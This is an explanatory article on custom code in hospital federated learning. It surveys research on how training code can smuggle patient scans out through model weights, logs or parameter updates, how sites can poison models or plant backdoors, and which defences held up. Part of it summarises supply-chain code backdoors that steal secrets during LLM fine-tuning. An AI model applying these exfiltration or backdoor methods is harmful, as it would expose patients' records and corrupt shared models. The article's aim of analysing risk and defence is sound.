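# Custom code in federated learning: the developer's need to update and the sites' need for protection

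## What is custom code in federated learning, and why is it disputed?

Federated learning is a way for several organisations to train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its data on its own machines. The developer sends a training program to each organisation instead of collecting the data centrally, as is usual. Each organisation runs the program on its data and sends back only results, such as changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Hospitals are the best-documented users, since privacy law makes it hard for them to pool patient records and a single hospital rarely sees enough cases of a rare disease. Each organisation therefore runs a program that someone else wrote, close to its own confidential records. Custom code, often called BYOC ("bring your own code"), is the part of that program that arrives with the developer's request and that the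 organisation had not already installed.

Suppose six hospitals are training a model to outline diseased tissue on lung scans. Halfway through, the model developer (the party that writes the training code and answers for the model) finds that the code misreads the spacing between image slices from one make of scanner. One hospital has been training on distorted images for weeks as a result. The correction takes four lines, but the faulty code runs inside the six hospitals' networks, on machines the developer has no right to access. If the hospitals accept custom code, the developer sends the corrected file with the next request. Otherwise, the site administrators, who control those machines, have to examine and install the correction at each hospital.

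The case is invented, but real projects have run into each part of it. *Real-world federated learning in radiology* (Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues, 2024) describes training a lung-scan model across six German university hospitals. One hurdle was an algorithm that failed on one site's data, which the researchers had to debug with that site's IT staff. Their least effective remedy was long video conferences in which engineers worked through the people on site instead of accessing the server themselves. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022), a much larger brain-tumour study with data from 71 sites, reports periods of training time lost to problems that harmed the shared model before anyone had identified them.

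### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its standard procedure. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, but the loop is much the same for hospitals, here called data-hosting sites, or sites for short:

1. The developer submits a job, the package of configuration, and sometimes code, that the sites are to run. A central server passes it on, together with the model's current parameters.
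2. Each site runs the training code on its own data, for one pass or several.
3. Each site returns its changed parameters to the server.
4. The server averages what it has received, giving more weight to sites with more data, and sends the average out as the start of the next round.

The job travels once, and the rest repeats until the model stops improving or the planned number of rounds is over. The averaging step is

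$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the parameters that site $k$ returns in round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples at that site, $n$ for the total over all $K$ sites, and $w_{t+1}$ for the new shared model.

Each site is weighted by its share of the data, $\frac{n_k}{n}$, so that when every site takes a single training step, the average equals the step that the pooled data would have produced. Site $k$ takes a step of size $\eta$ against its error gradient $g_k$, the direction in which its error grows fastest, and returns $w_t - \eta g_k$. The weighted average is then $w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} g_k$, which is exactly the pooled step. This equality no longer holds once sites take many steps between averages, and McMahan and colleagues relied on experiments to show that the procedure still works. The multi-step version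 needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the single-step version.

Suppose two hospitals train a shared model, and one of its parameters starts the round at 2.0. Hospital A has 300 scans and returns 2.4, while Hospital B has 100 scans and returns 1.6. Weighted by scan count, the new value is 0.75 × 2.4 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 2.2. (Some projects don't use these weights. Bujotzek and colleagues counted every hospital equally to serve each one's objective alike, which would give 2.0 here.) If B has the scanner that the code misreads, and correct code would have returned 2.4 there too, the average should have been 2.4. The fault has therefore lowered the shared parameter by 0.2 at both hospitals, and it will keep distorting the model each round until somebody replaces the code.

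The server cannot detect this from the number alone, because a hospital with unusual patients could also produce 1.6. Pati and colleagues had a similar problem with faulty data rather than faulty code. One site's tumour outlines contained errors, which the team recognised only after training had ended, from that site's low test scores. They suspect the errors did little damage because the site had contributed only 46 patients.

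Averaging also limits how much the code can differ between sites. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognising networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it did better on the full training set than either original network. The server averages position by position, so a given parameter has to play the same part in every copy. A correction that changes the network's structure must therefore reach every site before the next round, whereas one that only repairs how a single hospital reads its scans could go to that hospital alone.

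### Two meanings of "update"

In federated learning, "update" can mean two things. A parameter update is the set of changed numbers that a site returns automatically after a round. The main worry is that somebody may infer something about the patients from these numbers. A code update is a new version of the training code or its settings that enters the site at irregular intervals. What it can do depends on what the site's machine permits.

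The confusion is easy to find in print. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, look back on a three-year network of nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries and complain that "every model update needs a security review". They almost certainly mean a new version of something the site has to run, rather than a parameter update. The German lung-scan model trained for 1,000 rounds, and no hospital would hold a security review for each round.

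### What a job contains

The Nordic-Baltic network ran on NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source toolkit for federated learning from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and a FLARE job shows where custom code begins. NVIDIA prescribes a folder for the application, and Apheris, a company that builds on FLARE, describes the additional file that records which site gets which configuration. Put together, a job looks roughly like this:

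```
job/
  meta.json                     which site gets what
  app/
    config/
      config_fed_server.json    settings for the server
      config_fed_client.json    settings for the sites
    custom/
      my_trainer.py             the developer's own code
    resources/
      log_config.json           settings for the log
```

NVIDIA's *Unsafe Component Detection* explains that the configuration files name the components a job uses, and FLARE creates those components when the job starts. If every component is already installed at the site, the "custom" folder can stay empty. The developer of such a job can change only the settings that a component's author made adjustable, such as the step size or the number of passes over the data.

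A job with custom code differs from one without it by a file and a line of configuration. The developer puts a program such as `my_trainer.py` in the "custom" folder, and the configuration points to it with `"path": "my_trainer.SimpleTrainer"`. The site's machine then runs whatever that file contains. In the lung-scan case, the fault is in the code that reads the images, and changing a setting can fix it only if the original author made slice spacing configurable.

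Some software cannot run from configuration alone. Flower, another federated-learning framework, can run inside FLARE, but NVIDIA's *Flower Job Structure* requires all of the application's code to be in the "custom" folder, so every Flower job includes custom code.

### The four roles in FLARE

FLARE sorts the people in a project into four roles. According to NVIDIA's *Terminologies and Roles*, each project has exactly one Project Admin, who issues the credentials and runs the central server. An Org Admin manages one organisation's machines. A Lead is a scientist who runs the studies and submits jobs. A Member is a scientist who helps prepare a site and follows the work, usually without submitting anything. Newer versions let a person hold different roles in different studies.

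The model developer is thus a Lead, and the site administrator is an Org Admin. *NVFlare in Cancer Research*, a setup guide from OHSU Knight Cancer Institute and NCI for a cancer-research pilot, requires at least two accounts per institution because Org Admins may not submit jobs. Org Admins install the FLARE software on the site's machines and add the program libraries that jobs need. A Lead can start training at a distant hospital but cannot install anything there. So even a hospital that accepts custom code can delay a correction if the new version needs a library that its Org Admin has not yet added.

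Since version 2.2.1, each site has decided for itself whether to grant BYOC and to whom, and the Project Admin cannot decide for it. One of NVIDIA's stated design principles is that the central server cannot override a site's decision.

### The dispute

The fullest account of the conflict is *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance in Academic Medical Centers* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, *JMIR AI*, 2026), a paper from Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) and NVIDIA. It identifies BYOC as a likely point of contention between two roles with incompatible duties. The "Prime Site Lead", at the institution that developed the model, has to protect the model's security and performance, including its fairness to different groups of patients. The Org Admins at the other institutions have to protect their own data and systems, and may see code from outside as a threat.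 Where a site has BYOC switched off, the Prime Site Lead depends on the Org Admin or another administrator there for every change.

The developer's need to update code and the hospital's duty to protect patient data are both real, but they are hard to reconcile because each side answers for a different mistake. If four lines of code leak patient records, the hospital has to answer for it. If an administrator takes six weeks to approve those lines, the developer has to answer for a worse model, and the administrator may never notice the difference. An administrator who considers only the hospital's risk will therefore be slower than the developer would like, even with goodwill on both sides.

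Bottomly and colleagues add that the developer faces a risk too. Whoever gains control of a site's machine can read the developer's code, which may be confidential, and can alter it so that it damages the model or extracts data. Refusing BYOC doesn't remove this risk, because the training code has to be on the site's machine to run, whether it came with the job or the administrator installed it.

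The paper is a viewpoint article and doesn't count refused jobs or days lost. It draws on early experience with a network that the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) set up with OHSU and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. According to NCI's *Federated Learning*, more cancer centres have joined since, and the network's bylaws were still in progress in 2026. Two of the paper's seven authors, Holger Roth and Chester Chen, work for NVIDIA, which makes FLARE, the software that the paper uses as its example. This is a reason for care where the paper recommends FLARE's features. It matters less for the account of the dispute, which takes neither side. NVIDIA also acknowledges the sites' worry in its own manual, where *Identity Security* describes custom code as something that "could be a big concern to many organizations".

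People outside both institutions describe the same friction. Peltonen and Chomutare found that every debugging session needed expertise at the site, on top of the security reviews. In the brain-tumour study, the hospitals' security teams received the training platform's source code before their sites took part. A multi-centre project, *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, went further and built its system so that no algorithm could run at a site until the partners had approved it.

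The evidence is thin, however. Peltonen and Chomutare cite a review of 612 healthcare studies of federated learning, of which only 5.2 per cent involved real clinical use. That probably explains the lack of evidence, because a researcher running a simulation controls all the hospitals and doesn't have to ask an administrator for anything.

### Who could harm whom

Bottomly and colleagues consider a malicious individual inside an academic medical centre improbable and worry more about federations with outside partners, though they give no figures. This ranking of risks is plausible for a hospital that vets its own staff, but in a federation the developer and the sites are nearly all outside partners to one another.

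An intruder needs no role in the project. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026) lists three flaws, published on 6 May with a patch available. One could let a remote attacker gain higher privileges through the website where participants register. At worst, the three flaws could let an attacker run code.

Much of the trouble that the hospital projects describe comes from mistakes rather than attacks. The German team had frequent failures early on, until it traced some of them to nightly backups and other routine maintenance by the hospitals' IT staff. Bottomly and colleagues mention a careless Lead as well as a malicious one, because a large language model that memorises patient records exposes them even if the developer meant no harm.

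| Source of harm | Who suffers | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Sites and their patients | Code copies records out of the site, or trains a model that memorises them |
| Data-hosting site | Developer and other sites | The site copies or alters the code and the model, returns false parameter updates, or infers other sites' data from the shared model |
| Intruder at the developer or the central server | All sites | The intruder sends a harmful job in the developer's name, or reconstructs patient data from the parameter updates |
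| Intruder at a site | That site, the developer and other sites | The intruder reads local records and can do whatever a dishonest site could do |
| Honest mistake by the developer | All sites and future patients | Faulty code distorts every round until the sites replace it |
| Honest mistake by a site | Developer and other sites | Mislabelled data, an outdated copy of the code or a badly timed backup spoils or stops the training |

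## What can a developer's code do with a site's data?

Code that trains a model on patient records can do anything else with those records that the site's machine allows. In federated learning, the data stays at the hospital because the usual training program returns only parameters. A developer who is allowed to send custom code could send a program that returns something else.

Suppose the corrected file for the lung-scan model reaches one of the six hospitals with a malicious fifth line added to the four legitimate ones. The file has to read every training scan to train on it, so the hospital cannot protect the scans by denying the file access. The fifth line could get their contents out by opening its own network connection, writing them into the job's logs and reports, or hiding them in the parameter update, which the hospital sends out on purpose.

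### Direct sending over the network

When a site accepts custom code on FLARE's default terms, its machine runs whatever Python program the job contains, including one that uploads files to a cloud service. NVIDIA says this in a post on version 2.3.2, and adds that the code can change between jobs without the site detecting it. The post promotes a new way for sites to check code, so NVIDIA had a reason to stress the danger, but it is right that encryption doesn't remove it. Encryption protects records from interception between the hospital and the server, but the developer's code runs at the hospital, where the records have to be readable.

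The size of medical images would do little to stop a developer's code from sending them out of a hospital. An abdominal CT scan of 100 slices, each 512 by 512 pixels at two bytes per pixel, takes up about 52 MB. A connection of 100 megabits per second could send it in roughly four seconds, and a training job can run for days. A hospital can greatly reduce the risk by blocking connections to unknown addresses, but it cannot block the job's link to the central server without leaving the project.

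### Logs and other outputs

A developer whose code fails at a distant hospital wants to read the error message, so FLARE sends a job's log to the server while the job is running. According to NVIDIA's *Live Log Streaming*, this is the default, and a site can opt out with one line in its settings file. NVIDIA's configuration guide explains that if the line is missing, FLARE treats streaming as allowed, so a hospital may share its logs without ever having decided to.

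The log contains whatever the code writes into it, so it can expose patient data even when the developer means no harm. For example, a program that stops at a damaged scan will often print the file's name, which may include the patient's name. Logs are poorly suited to copying images but work well for tables. At 100 characters per patient, 10,000 records with age, postcode and diagnosis fit into 1 MB.

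Performance figures and summary statistics leave the site too. If a hospital reports the average age of its patients with a certain rare tumour and has only one such patient, it reveals that patient's age. Blocking these outputs would prevent such disclosures, but developers need them to find faults remotely.

### The parameter update

A site can block the network and switch off the logs, but it has to return parameters or there is no federated learning. The update is a long list of numbers that nobody can interpret by eye, and the space it takes up sets a rough limit on what it could hide. Take a network with 25.6 million parameters of 32 bits each, which makes an update of about 102 MB. A CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels at 12 bits per pixel takes up about 0.39 MB. If the update carried nothing but slices, it could hold

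$$\frac{25.6 \times 10^{6} \times 32\ \text{bits}}{512 \times 512 \times 12\ \text{bits}} \approx 260$$

of them, uncompressed. That is two or three whole scans, and the update would contain no training at all.

Over 1,000 rounds, the number in the German project, updates of this size would add up to about 102 GB, or some 2,600 scans of 100 slices. Compression raises the number of scans further, by a factor that depends on how exact the copies have to be.

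The way a project trains can reduce how much data an update can carry. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a tutorial report on privacy leaks in federated fine-tuning, points out that many projects start from a model that is already accurate, so each site may change only a few thousand parameters. An update of 5,000 parameters takes up 20 kB, a twentieth of one uncompressed slice, but that is still enough for 200 patient records of 100 characters each.

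### Experiments with data hidden in models

A developer's training code can hide a site's data in a model that still performs its intended task. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a provider who supplies training code, never sees it run, and later obtains the finished model. It assumes that the code runs in isolation and cannot communicate, so data can leave only through the model. One of the paper's text classifiers carried 70 per cent of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy. In another test, the researchers could only submit inputs to the model and read its outputs, each of which revealed one bit. They still recovered 17 complete faces from the training set of a gender classifier. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a model's accuracy whether the model also contains patient data.

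*Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a simulated federation of 20 participants. The server, acting as the attacker, distributed training code with a few added lines that made each participant's model memorise images alongside its normal task. The researchers targeted 512 images from one participant's share of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and counted all 512 as recovered. With larger photographs, they recovered about 64.

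A CIFAR-10 image measures 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so all 512 together hold about 1.6 MB, as much as four CT slices. The copies also got worse as the number of images rose. On a common similarity scale, where 1 means identical, they averaged 1.00 for 64 images and 0.79 for 512. Memorising 512 images from a set of 4,000 added 19 seconds to the 33 seconds that ordinary training took.

Hospital scans are far larger, and most of the evidence about them comes from a group at the French research institute Inria. The group studied data lakes, which are protected stores where outside researchers may train models and export the finished model but not the data. *Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2022) first showed that an attacker could compress scans with a neural network and hide the result in the exported model.

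*Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2025), a second paper by the same three researchers, developed the method much further. It used two public collections: LiTS, with abdominal CT scans from 130 patients for training and 70 for testing, and BraTS, with 1,251 brain MRI cases for training and 219 for validation. The model's official task was to outline the liver or the brain tumour. In one version of the attack, the attacker brought in a compression network trained elsewhere. In the other, the attacker trained the network inside the data lake, which gave sharper copies of the images but meant that the decompression part had to leave with the model.

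The paper estimates that an exported 300 MB model could carry 100 scans or more. Without compression, a file of that size would hold fewer than six of the larger CT scans. The copies were not exact, but they scored about 0.996 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, and the researchers found them hard to tell from the originals. CT scans shrank to about 1/67 of the size that ordinary lossless compression achieves. MRI scans shrank to only about 1/8 of that size, because the large empty background of a brain image already compresses well with lossless methods.

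Stealing the scans did little harm to the official segmentation models, which still worked well enough to persuade a data owner that the project had succeeded. The stolen scans were also good enough to train new models. In the 2022 experiments, a liver model trained on stolen scans reached an overlap of 0.926 with the expert outlines, compared with 0.928 for one trained on the originals. The official liver model scored lower, at 0.866, because it shared its first layers with the compression network.

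The newest attack of this kind extracts far more images but reproduces them less faithfully. In *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement*, Thellier, Li and colleagues (2026) stored up to 99 MRI volumes of 153 slices each in a 30 MB model. That is 15,147 slices, whereas only about 260 would fit uncompressed at two bytes per pixel. Using a tenth of the model's capacity for storage lowered the overlap score for brain tumours from 77.0 to 73.9 out of 100, and for liver tumours from 81.5 to 81.0.

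The copies are approximate, however. The brain images scored 0.83 for similarity and the abdominal ones 0.53. The researchers did not test whether anyone could identify a patient or read a diagnosis from them. A network that rebuilds an image from so little information has to fill in much of the detail from other patients' images. The "99 volumes" are therefore not necessarily 99 usable medical records, though even some usable records would be a problem for a hospital.

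In these experiments the attacker is usually the developer, but an honest developer can also pass on somebody else's malicious code. Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, hid data-stealing code in a helper component of the kind developers download from public repositories, and recovered 100 small images almost exactly from the finished model. They say this could happen in federated learning, but they did not test it there. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, hid similar code in the program files that come with open language models. They recovered over 98 per cent of the targeted secrets, such as passwords for online services and identity numbers, by querying a model that its owner had trained offline.

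An attacker may also want much less than an image, such as whether a given record was in the training set. Chen and Pattabiraman (2025), in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, changed training code so that the finished model revealed this. They identified over 99 per cent of the training records while wrongly flagging one in a thousand records from outside the set, and the model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average. The attacker must already hold the record in question, but if every patient in the training set has the same rare cancer, membership reveals the diagnosis. Membership takes only one bit per patient to record, so the update has enough space to carry it.

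### Which mitigations held up

Several of these researchers also tested ways to destroy the hidden data. Gong and colleagues tried several defences, including capping the size of the training signal at each step, known as clipping, and adding random noise to that signal. Li, Ayache and Delingette added noise to the finished model instead. In *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning* (2025), Thellier, Li and colleagues had the data owner train the model a little longer before release, changing its early layers most. They tested this on the compression attack and on an older one called Transpose, which makes a classifier memorise images.

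| Mitigation | Tested by | Recovered without it | Recovered with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping during training | Gong and colleagues | 512 of 512 tiny photographs | 511 |
| Noise during training, stronger of two levels | Gong and colleagues | 512 of 512 tiny photographs | 431 |
| The same noise, larger photographs of faces | Gong and colleagues | 32 of 32 | 14 |
| Noise on the finished model | Li, Ayache and Delingette | 100 or more scans | None, or a few if the attacker had prepared for noise |
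| Extra training before release, Transpose attack | Thellier and colleagues (2025) | Chest X-rays at similarity 0.71 | Similarity 0.13 |
| Extra training before release, newest attack | Thellier and colleagues (2026) | Brain MRI at similarity 0.83 | Similarity 0.68 |

How well noise added to the finished model protects the scans depends on whether the attacker expects it. A small amount of noise made every tightly compressed scan unreadable. An attacker who foresaw the noise could store the scans in a more noise-resistant form that takes 30 to 40 times the space, which cut the number that fit in a model of about 626 MB to 4 CT scans or 42 MRI scans. Noise strong enough to destroy these as well would have seriously damaged the model's segmentation.

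Li, Ayache and Delingette call this noise differential privacy, but the term normally has a stricter meaning, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person's data. They did not test the usual way to obtain that limit, which is to cap each record's influence during training and add noise in proportion. Thellier and colleagues also left it out in 2026, noting that strong settings are known to make medical-imaging models much worse. So nobody in this line of work has tested strict differential privacy, the protection with the strongest theoretical basis, against the attack that recovers the most data.

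In 2025, extra training before release seemed to be the practical defence because it made the stolen images useless. Classifiers trained on them did no better than guessing, though in one case a chest X-ray model did not regain its accuracy after the extra training. A year later, much the same group published an attack that still works after this training, so a mitigation that defeats today's published attack may not defeat the next one.

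### Memorisation without intent

A model can also retain patient data unintentionally. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, called this unintended memorisation. A network picks up rare details of its training data that are irrelevant to its task, even while its performance on new data is still improving, so training for too long is not the only cause. The risk is greatest for models that generate text, since a user may be able to extract a memorised passage by entering the right opening words. Bottomly and colleagues' careless developer, whose language model memorises patient records, is an example of this problem.

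A site needs different checks for accidental memorisation and deliberate extraction. When memorisation is accidental, nobody chooses which records the model keeps, and the amount depends on the model, the data and the length of training. Carlini and colleagues measured it by planting invented secrets, called canaries, in the training data and testing how strongly the model favoured them afterwards. A hospital could do the same with an invented patient. The test works because ordinary training code treats the invented patient's record like any other. The developer of malicious code chooses what it stores, so a good result with canaries is no evidence that such code is absent. Reading the code does little against accidental memorisation, because the code contains nothing wrong.

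### From the laboratory to a real federation

Most of the experiments with medical images involved one data owner and one finished model. In a federation, however, the server averages the updates that sites return. Whether averaging protects anyone depends on who sees the updates beforehand. In the standard procedure, the server receives each site's parameters separately. If the developer runs the server, they receive one complete update from each hospital every round, and the experimental results apply almost directly. Li, Ayache and Delingette pointed this out in 2022 and estimated that an update of less than 100 MB could carry about 50 CT scans out of a hospital, since the part needed for decompression could stay on the server.

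FLARE gives control of the server to the Project Admin, not the Lead. This helps only if the server doesn't run the Lead's custom code, which could save each update before averaging it. Some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update. Gong and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the training code could get around secure aggregation in systems that also shorten updates to save bandwidth, but they offer only reasoning for this and no measurement.

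Hidden data is harder to recover for someone who sees only the average of the sites' updates. With six hospitals of equal weight, averaging shrinks a value hidden in one hospital's update to a sixth and mixes it with values from the other five, and the next round starts from that mixture. Li, Zhang and Luo (2026), in *FedCVESA*, examined this problem with 10 simulated participants and 100 rounds. They expected ordinary averaging to overwrite the hidden images, so their attacker also changed how the server averaged. With that change, they recovered recognisable images from the shared model, up to 50 from each participant, while its accuracy stayed close to normal. The images were as tiny as those of Gong and colleagues, and *FedCVESA* describes the setting as a proof of concept. The result is a reason for a federation not to let the developer control the averaging code.

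Averaging does not reliably erase text, which takes up far less space than images. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), one malicious participant among ten used poisoned training data to extract 83 to 100 per cent of 100 targeted secrets held by the other nine, after 80 rounds of normal averaging. The attacker had no control over the server or the others' code. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) reports that a participant reconstructed whole sentences word for word from a single averaged update. Neither attack requires custom code at the victim's site. Since ordinary training and averaging can leak this much, code written to leak data should be able to extract no less, at least for short pieces of text.

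In a real hospital federation, a developer who can send custom code and read individual updates could very probably take recognisable scans, and would have many rounds in which to try. A developer who can send code but sees only averages could probably take short records or learn who was in the training set. No experiment has yet combined large medical scans, several real hospitals and untampered averaging, so how much a developer could take in that case is a guess.

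The research reports no known case of a developer's code stealing data from a working federation. The experiments with medical scans used public research collections. Chen and Pattabiraman cite real cases in which attackers planted malicious code in machine-learning software, but these did not involve federated learning. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because the stolen data would leave in the parameter update, a file the hospital had agreed to send. The hospital's records would still be in place and its network logs would look normal.

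## What can a site do to the developer's code and model?

A developer who trains a model at a hospital has to put the code and the model, including its weights (parameters), on a machine that the hospital controls. The site administrator can read, copy and change all of it, and so can an intruder who takes over the administrator's account.

Suppose one of the six hospitals in the lung-scan project part-owns a company with a rival product. After round 600, an administrator there copies the current weights, and the hospital leaves the project. The hospital now has a model trained on data from patients at all six hospitals. The weights may take up only about 102 MB, so copying them takes seconds. The other hospitals would probably never find out, because the server sends the weights to each site as a normal part of training.

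### Copying the code and the weights

The value of a copy of the model depends on the project. If every hospital will receive the finished model anyway, an early copy is of little use to any of them. A company that brings in a model it has spent years training has much more to lose, and sites can copy that model from the first round, when the server sends them the starting weights.

The code theft that Bottomly and colleagues warn of can happen with or without BYOC, because the code has to be on the site's machine either way. Code that an administrator installed by hand may even be easier to steal than code that arrives with a job, because it stays on the machine between jobs.

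BYOC indirectly affects what a developer can lose. A job that uses only FLARE's standard components contains no confidential code, because FLARE is open source, so its developer has only weights and settings to lose. A developer with a secret training method cannot rely on those components alone.

Encrypting the parameter updates doesn't stop a site from copying the model. FLARE can encrypt the updates so that the server averages them without reading them, but the sites can decrypt the model they receive because they have to train it. A developer can also scramble the code to make it hard to read. This slows a thief down, but the processor still has to run the real instructions, and whoever controls the machine can observe them.

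### False results from a site

A developer's signature on the code protects it on the way to a site but not after it arrives. *Bringing the Algorithms to the Data* (de Arruda Botelho Herr, Graf and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from Germany in which an analysis program travels from one hospital to the next. Each hospital checks the developer's signature first, so it can detect whether the previous hospital altered the program. But a hospital could privately run an altered copy and then pass on the original program with false results, and the signature would still be valid. The researchers class the hospitals as "honest-but-curious", mainly because the system relies on them to use real data.

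In federated learning, a dishonest site doesn't even have to alter the code. It can ignore the code and return numbers of its own. Suppose a parameter stands at 2.0, and five honest hospitals return 1.6, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The sixth wants the new shared value to be 3.0. If all six count equally, it has to return

$$6 \times 3.0 - (1.6 + 2.0 + 2.1 + 2.2 + 2.3) = 7.8$$

The sixth hospital doesn't know the other five values, but late in training they barely change from one round to the next. If it assumes that all five hospitals will return 2.0, it sends 8.0 and the average comes out at 3.03. A single site that does this for every parameter can replace the shared model with almost any model it likes.

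If the server weights sites by their number of scans, a site can also gain influence by overstating that number. In the earlier example with two hospitals, Hospital B had 100 scans and Hospital A had 300. If B claims 900, its weight rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and the shared parameter falls from 2.2 to 1.8.

The replacement could be a model that performs badly, but the other hospitals would probably notice that. A backdoor is harder to find. It is a hidden rule that changes the model's output only when the input contains a certain signal, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan. Tests on ordinary scans don't reveal it, because those scans don't have the mark.

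A dishonest site can also use the shared model to learn about the other sites. If there are only two hospitals, each can calculate what the other returned. Hospital A knows that the average is 2.2, that it returned 2.4 and that its weight is 0.75, so Hospital B must have returned (2.2 − 0.75 × 2.4) / 0.25 = 1.6. Hiding the individual updates from the server doesn't prevent this. With six hospitals, each can work out only the combined contribution of the other five, but that can still be revealing, as the participant's attack in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* showed.

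### Defences in the averaging step

The server can limit how much any one site affects the average. It can cap the size of each change. If the server in the example allows no parameter to move by more than 0.4 in a round, it cuts the dishonest site's 7.8 to 2.4, and the average is 2.1 instead of 3.0. The server can also use a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. In the example, this removes 7.8 and 1.6, and the other four values average 2.15.

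Both methods leave the attacker some influence. The trimmed mean would have been 2.10 with only the five honest hospitals, so the attacker shifted it by 0.05, and it can try again every round. It doesn't need an extreme value, since returning 2.3 would have had the same effect as 7.8.

Trimming can also discard values from honest sites. The server discarded 1.6 along with the false value, and 1.6 may have come from a hospital with unusual patients, whose data the project particularly needed. A developer who has to show that the model works for different groups of patients would have reason to be wary of this defence.

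Guo, Paverd and colleagues point out in *VerifiableFL* (2024) that trimmed means and similar methods need a majority of honest participants. In a federation of six, that means at least four, and with two hospitals the methods offer no protection. They also conflict with protecting patients, because the server can cap or discard a single hospital's values only if it can examine them, which secure aggregation prevents. More elaborate cryptography can enforce some limits on hidden values, but it requires more computation.

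### Watermarks

A developer who cannot prevent copying can use a watermark to help prove it afterwards. A watermark is a pattern that the developer trains into the model, such as prearranged wrong answers to a set of secret test images. An independently trained model would be very unlikely to give the same answers, so a suspect model that gives them is probably a copy.

To check for a watermark, the developer first has to find the suspect model and get access to it, which is unlikely if a hospital uses its copy internally. Further training may also weaken the watermark. The developer can use it to tell which hospital leaked the model only if the server sent each one a slightly different version.

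If the training code embeds the watermark at the sites, a dishonest site can find out what the watermark is by reading the code. The developer would do better to embed it at the server, and may have to renew it as later rounds of training weaken it. A watermark doesn't protect the training code or stop a site from returning false results.

### Hardware that shuts out the machine's owner

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor protects even from the computer's owner. The processor encrypts that part's memory with a key that the owner's software never receives. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it started there. A developer can check this statement remotely before sending the machine anything secret.

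On servers, the protected part is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can start and stop a protected one but is not supposed to be able to read it. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. NVIDIA's newer GPUs extend the protection to the chips that do most of the computation in training. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the link between processor and GPU is encrypted, and the GPU releases its session keys only after it passes attestation.

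FLARE has a design for hospitals that want to run such machines on their own premises. It is still a technical preview, according to NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI*, and developers have to write to the FLARE team for the scripts that build the machine. It requires an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 or Blackwell GPU, and Intel support is due in a later release. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* sets out the procedure, which in outline is as follows:

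1. The Project Admin has somebody build an image, a file that holds the complete contents of the virtual machine: the operating system, FLARE, the approved training code and the model's weights.
2. The builder encrypts the main part of the image. The key goes to a key service outside the hospital, together with the hash, or fingerprint, that the start-up software should have.
3. The hospital's Org Admin copies the image to a suitable machine, attaches the training data and starts it.
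4. The processor computes the hash of the start-up software and signs it. That software includes a small program, InitApp, whose task is to ask for the key.
5. InitApp sends the signed hash to the key service. If it matches the expected one, the service releases the key and the virtual machine can read its own disk. If not, the disk stays locked.
6. A second check covers both the processor and the GPU, and then training can start.
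7. During training, FLARE repeats the checks at intervals. Each machine checks itself, and the server and the sites check one another.

The disk is encrypted because attestation measures only the software the processor loads at the start, not the files on the disk, which include the training code. A hospital could therefore alter the training code on an unencrypted disk and still pass the check. With encryption, it needs the key to make a meaningful change to the code, and it doesn't get the key if it alters the program that requests it. On AMD's processors, the measurement covers only the firmware by default, so the person who sets up the machine has to turn on an option called `kernel-hashes` to include the core of the operating system and InitApp.

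Once the machine is running, nobody can log in, not even the hospital's administrator. A firewall inside the machine allows only listed connections, such as those to the FLARE server and the attestation service.

### Who still has to trust whom

NVIDIA states two assumptions openly: everyone fully trusts the person who builds the image, including the machine they build it on, and everyone trusts the key service. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, adds the chip maker and whoever physically holds the machine. Sorted by party, this comes to:

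| Party | Has to trust | To do what |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | AMD and NVIDIA | Make chips that keep their keys secret and sign only true statements |
| Developer | Operator of the key service | Release the key only to an unaltered machine |
| Developer | Site | Leave the hardware alone and supply genuine data |
| Developer and sites | Builder of the image | Include the approved code and nothing else |
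| Developer and sites | Project Admin | Pass on the finished model to those entitled to it |
| Sites | One another | Supply genuine data |

The builder has the most power of anyone in the table, because they see the code and the weights unencrypted and decide what the image contains. According to the primer, attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". If the builder added the malicious fifth line from the earlier example, which copies scans out of the hospital, every attestation would still succeed, because the key service compares the machine with the values that the builder registered.

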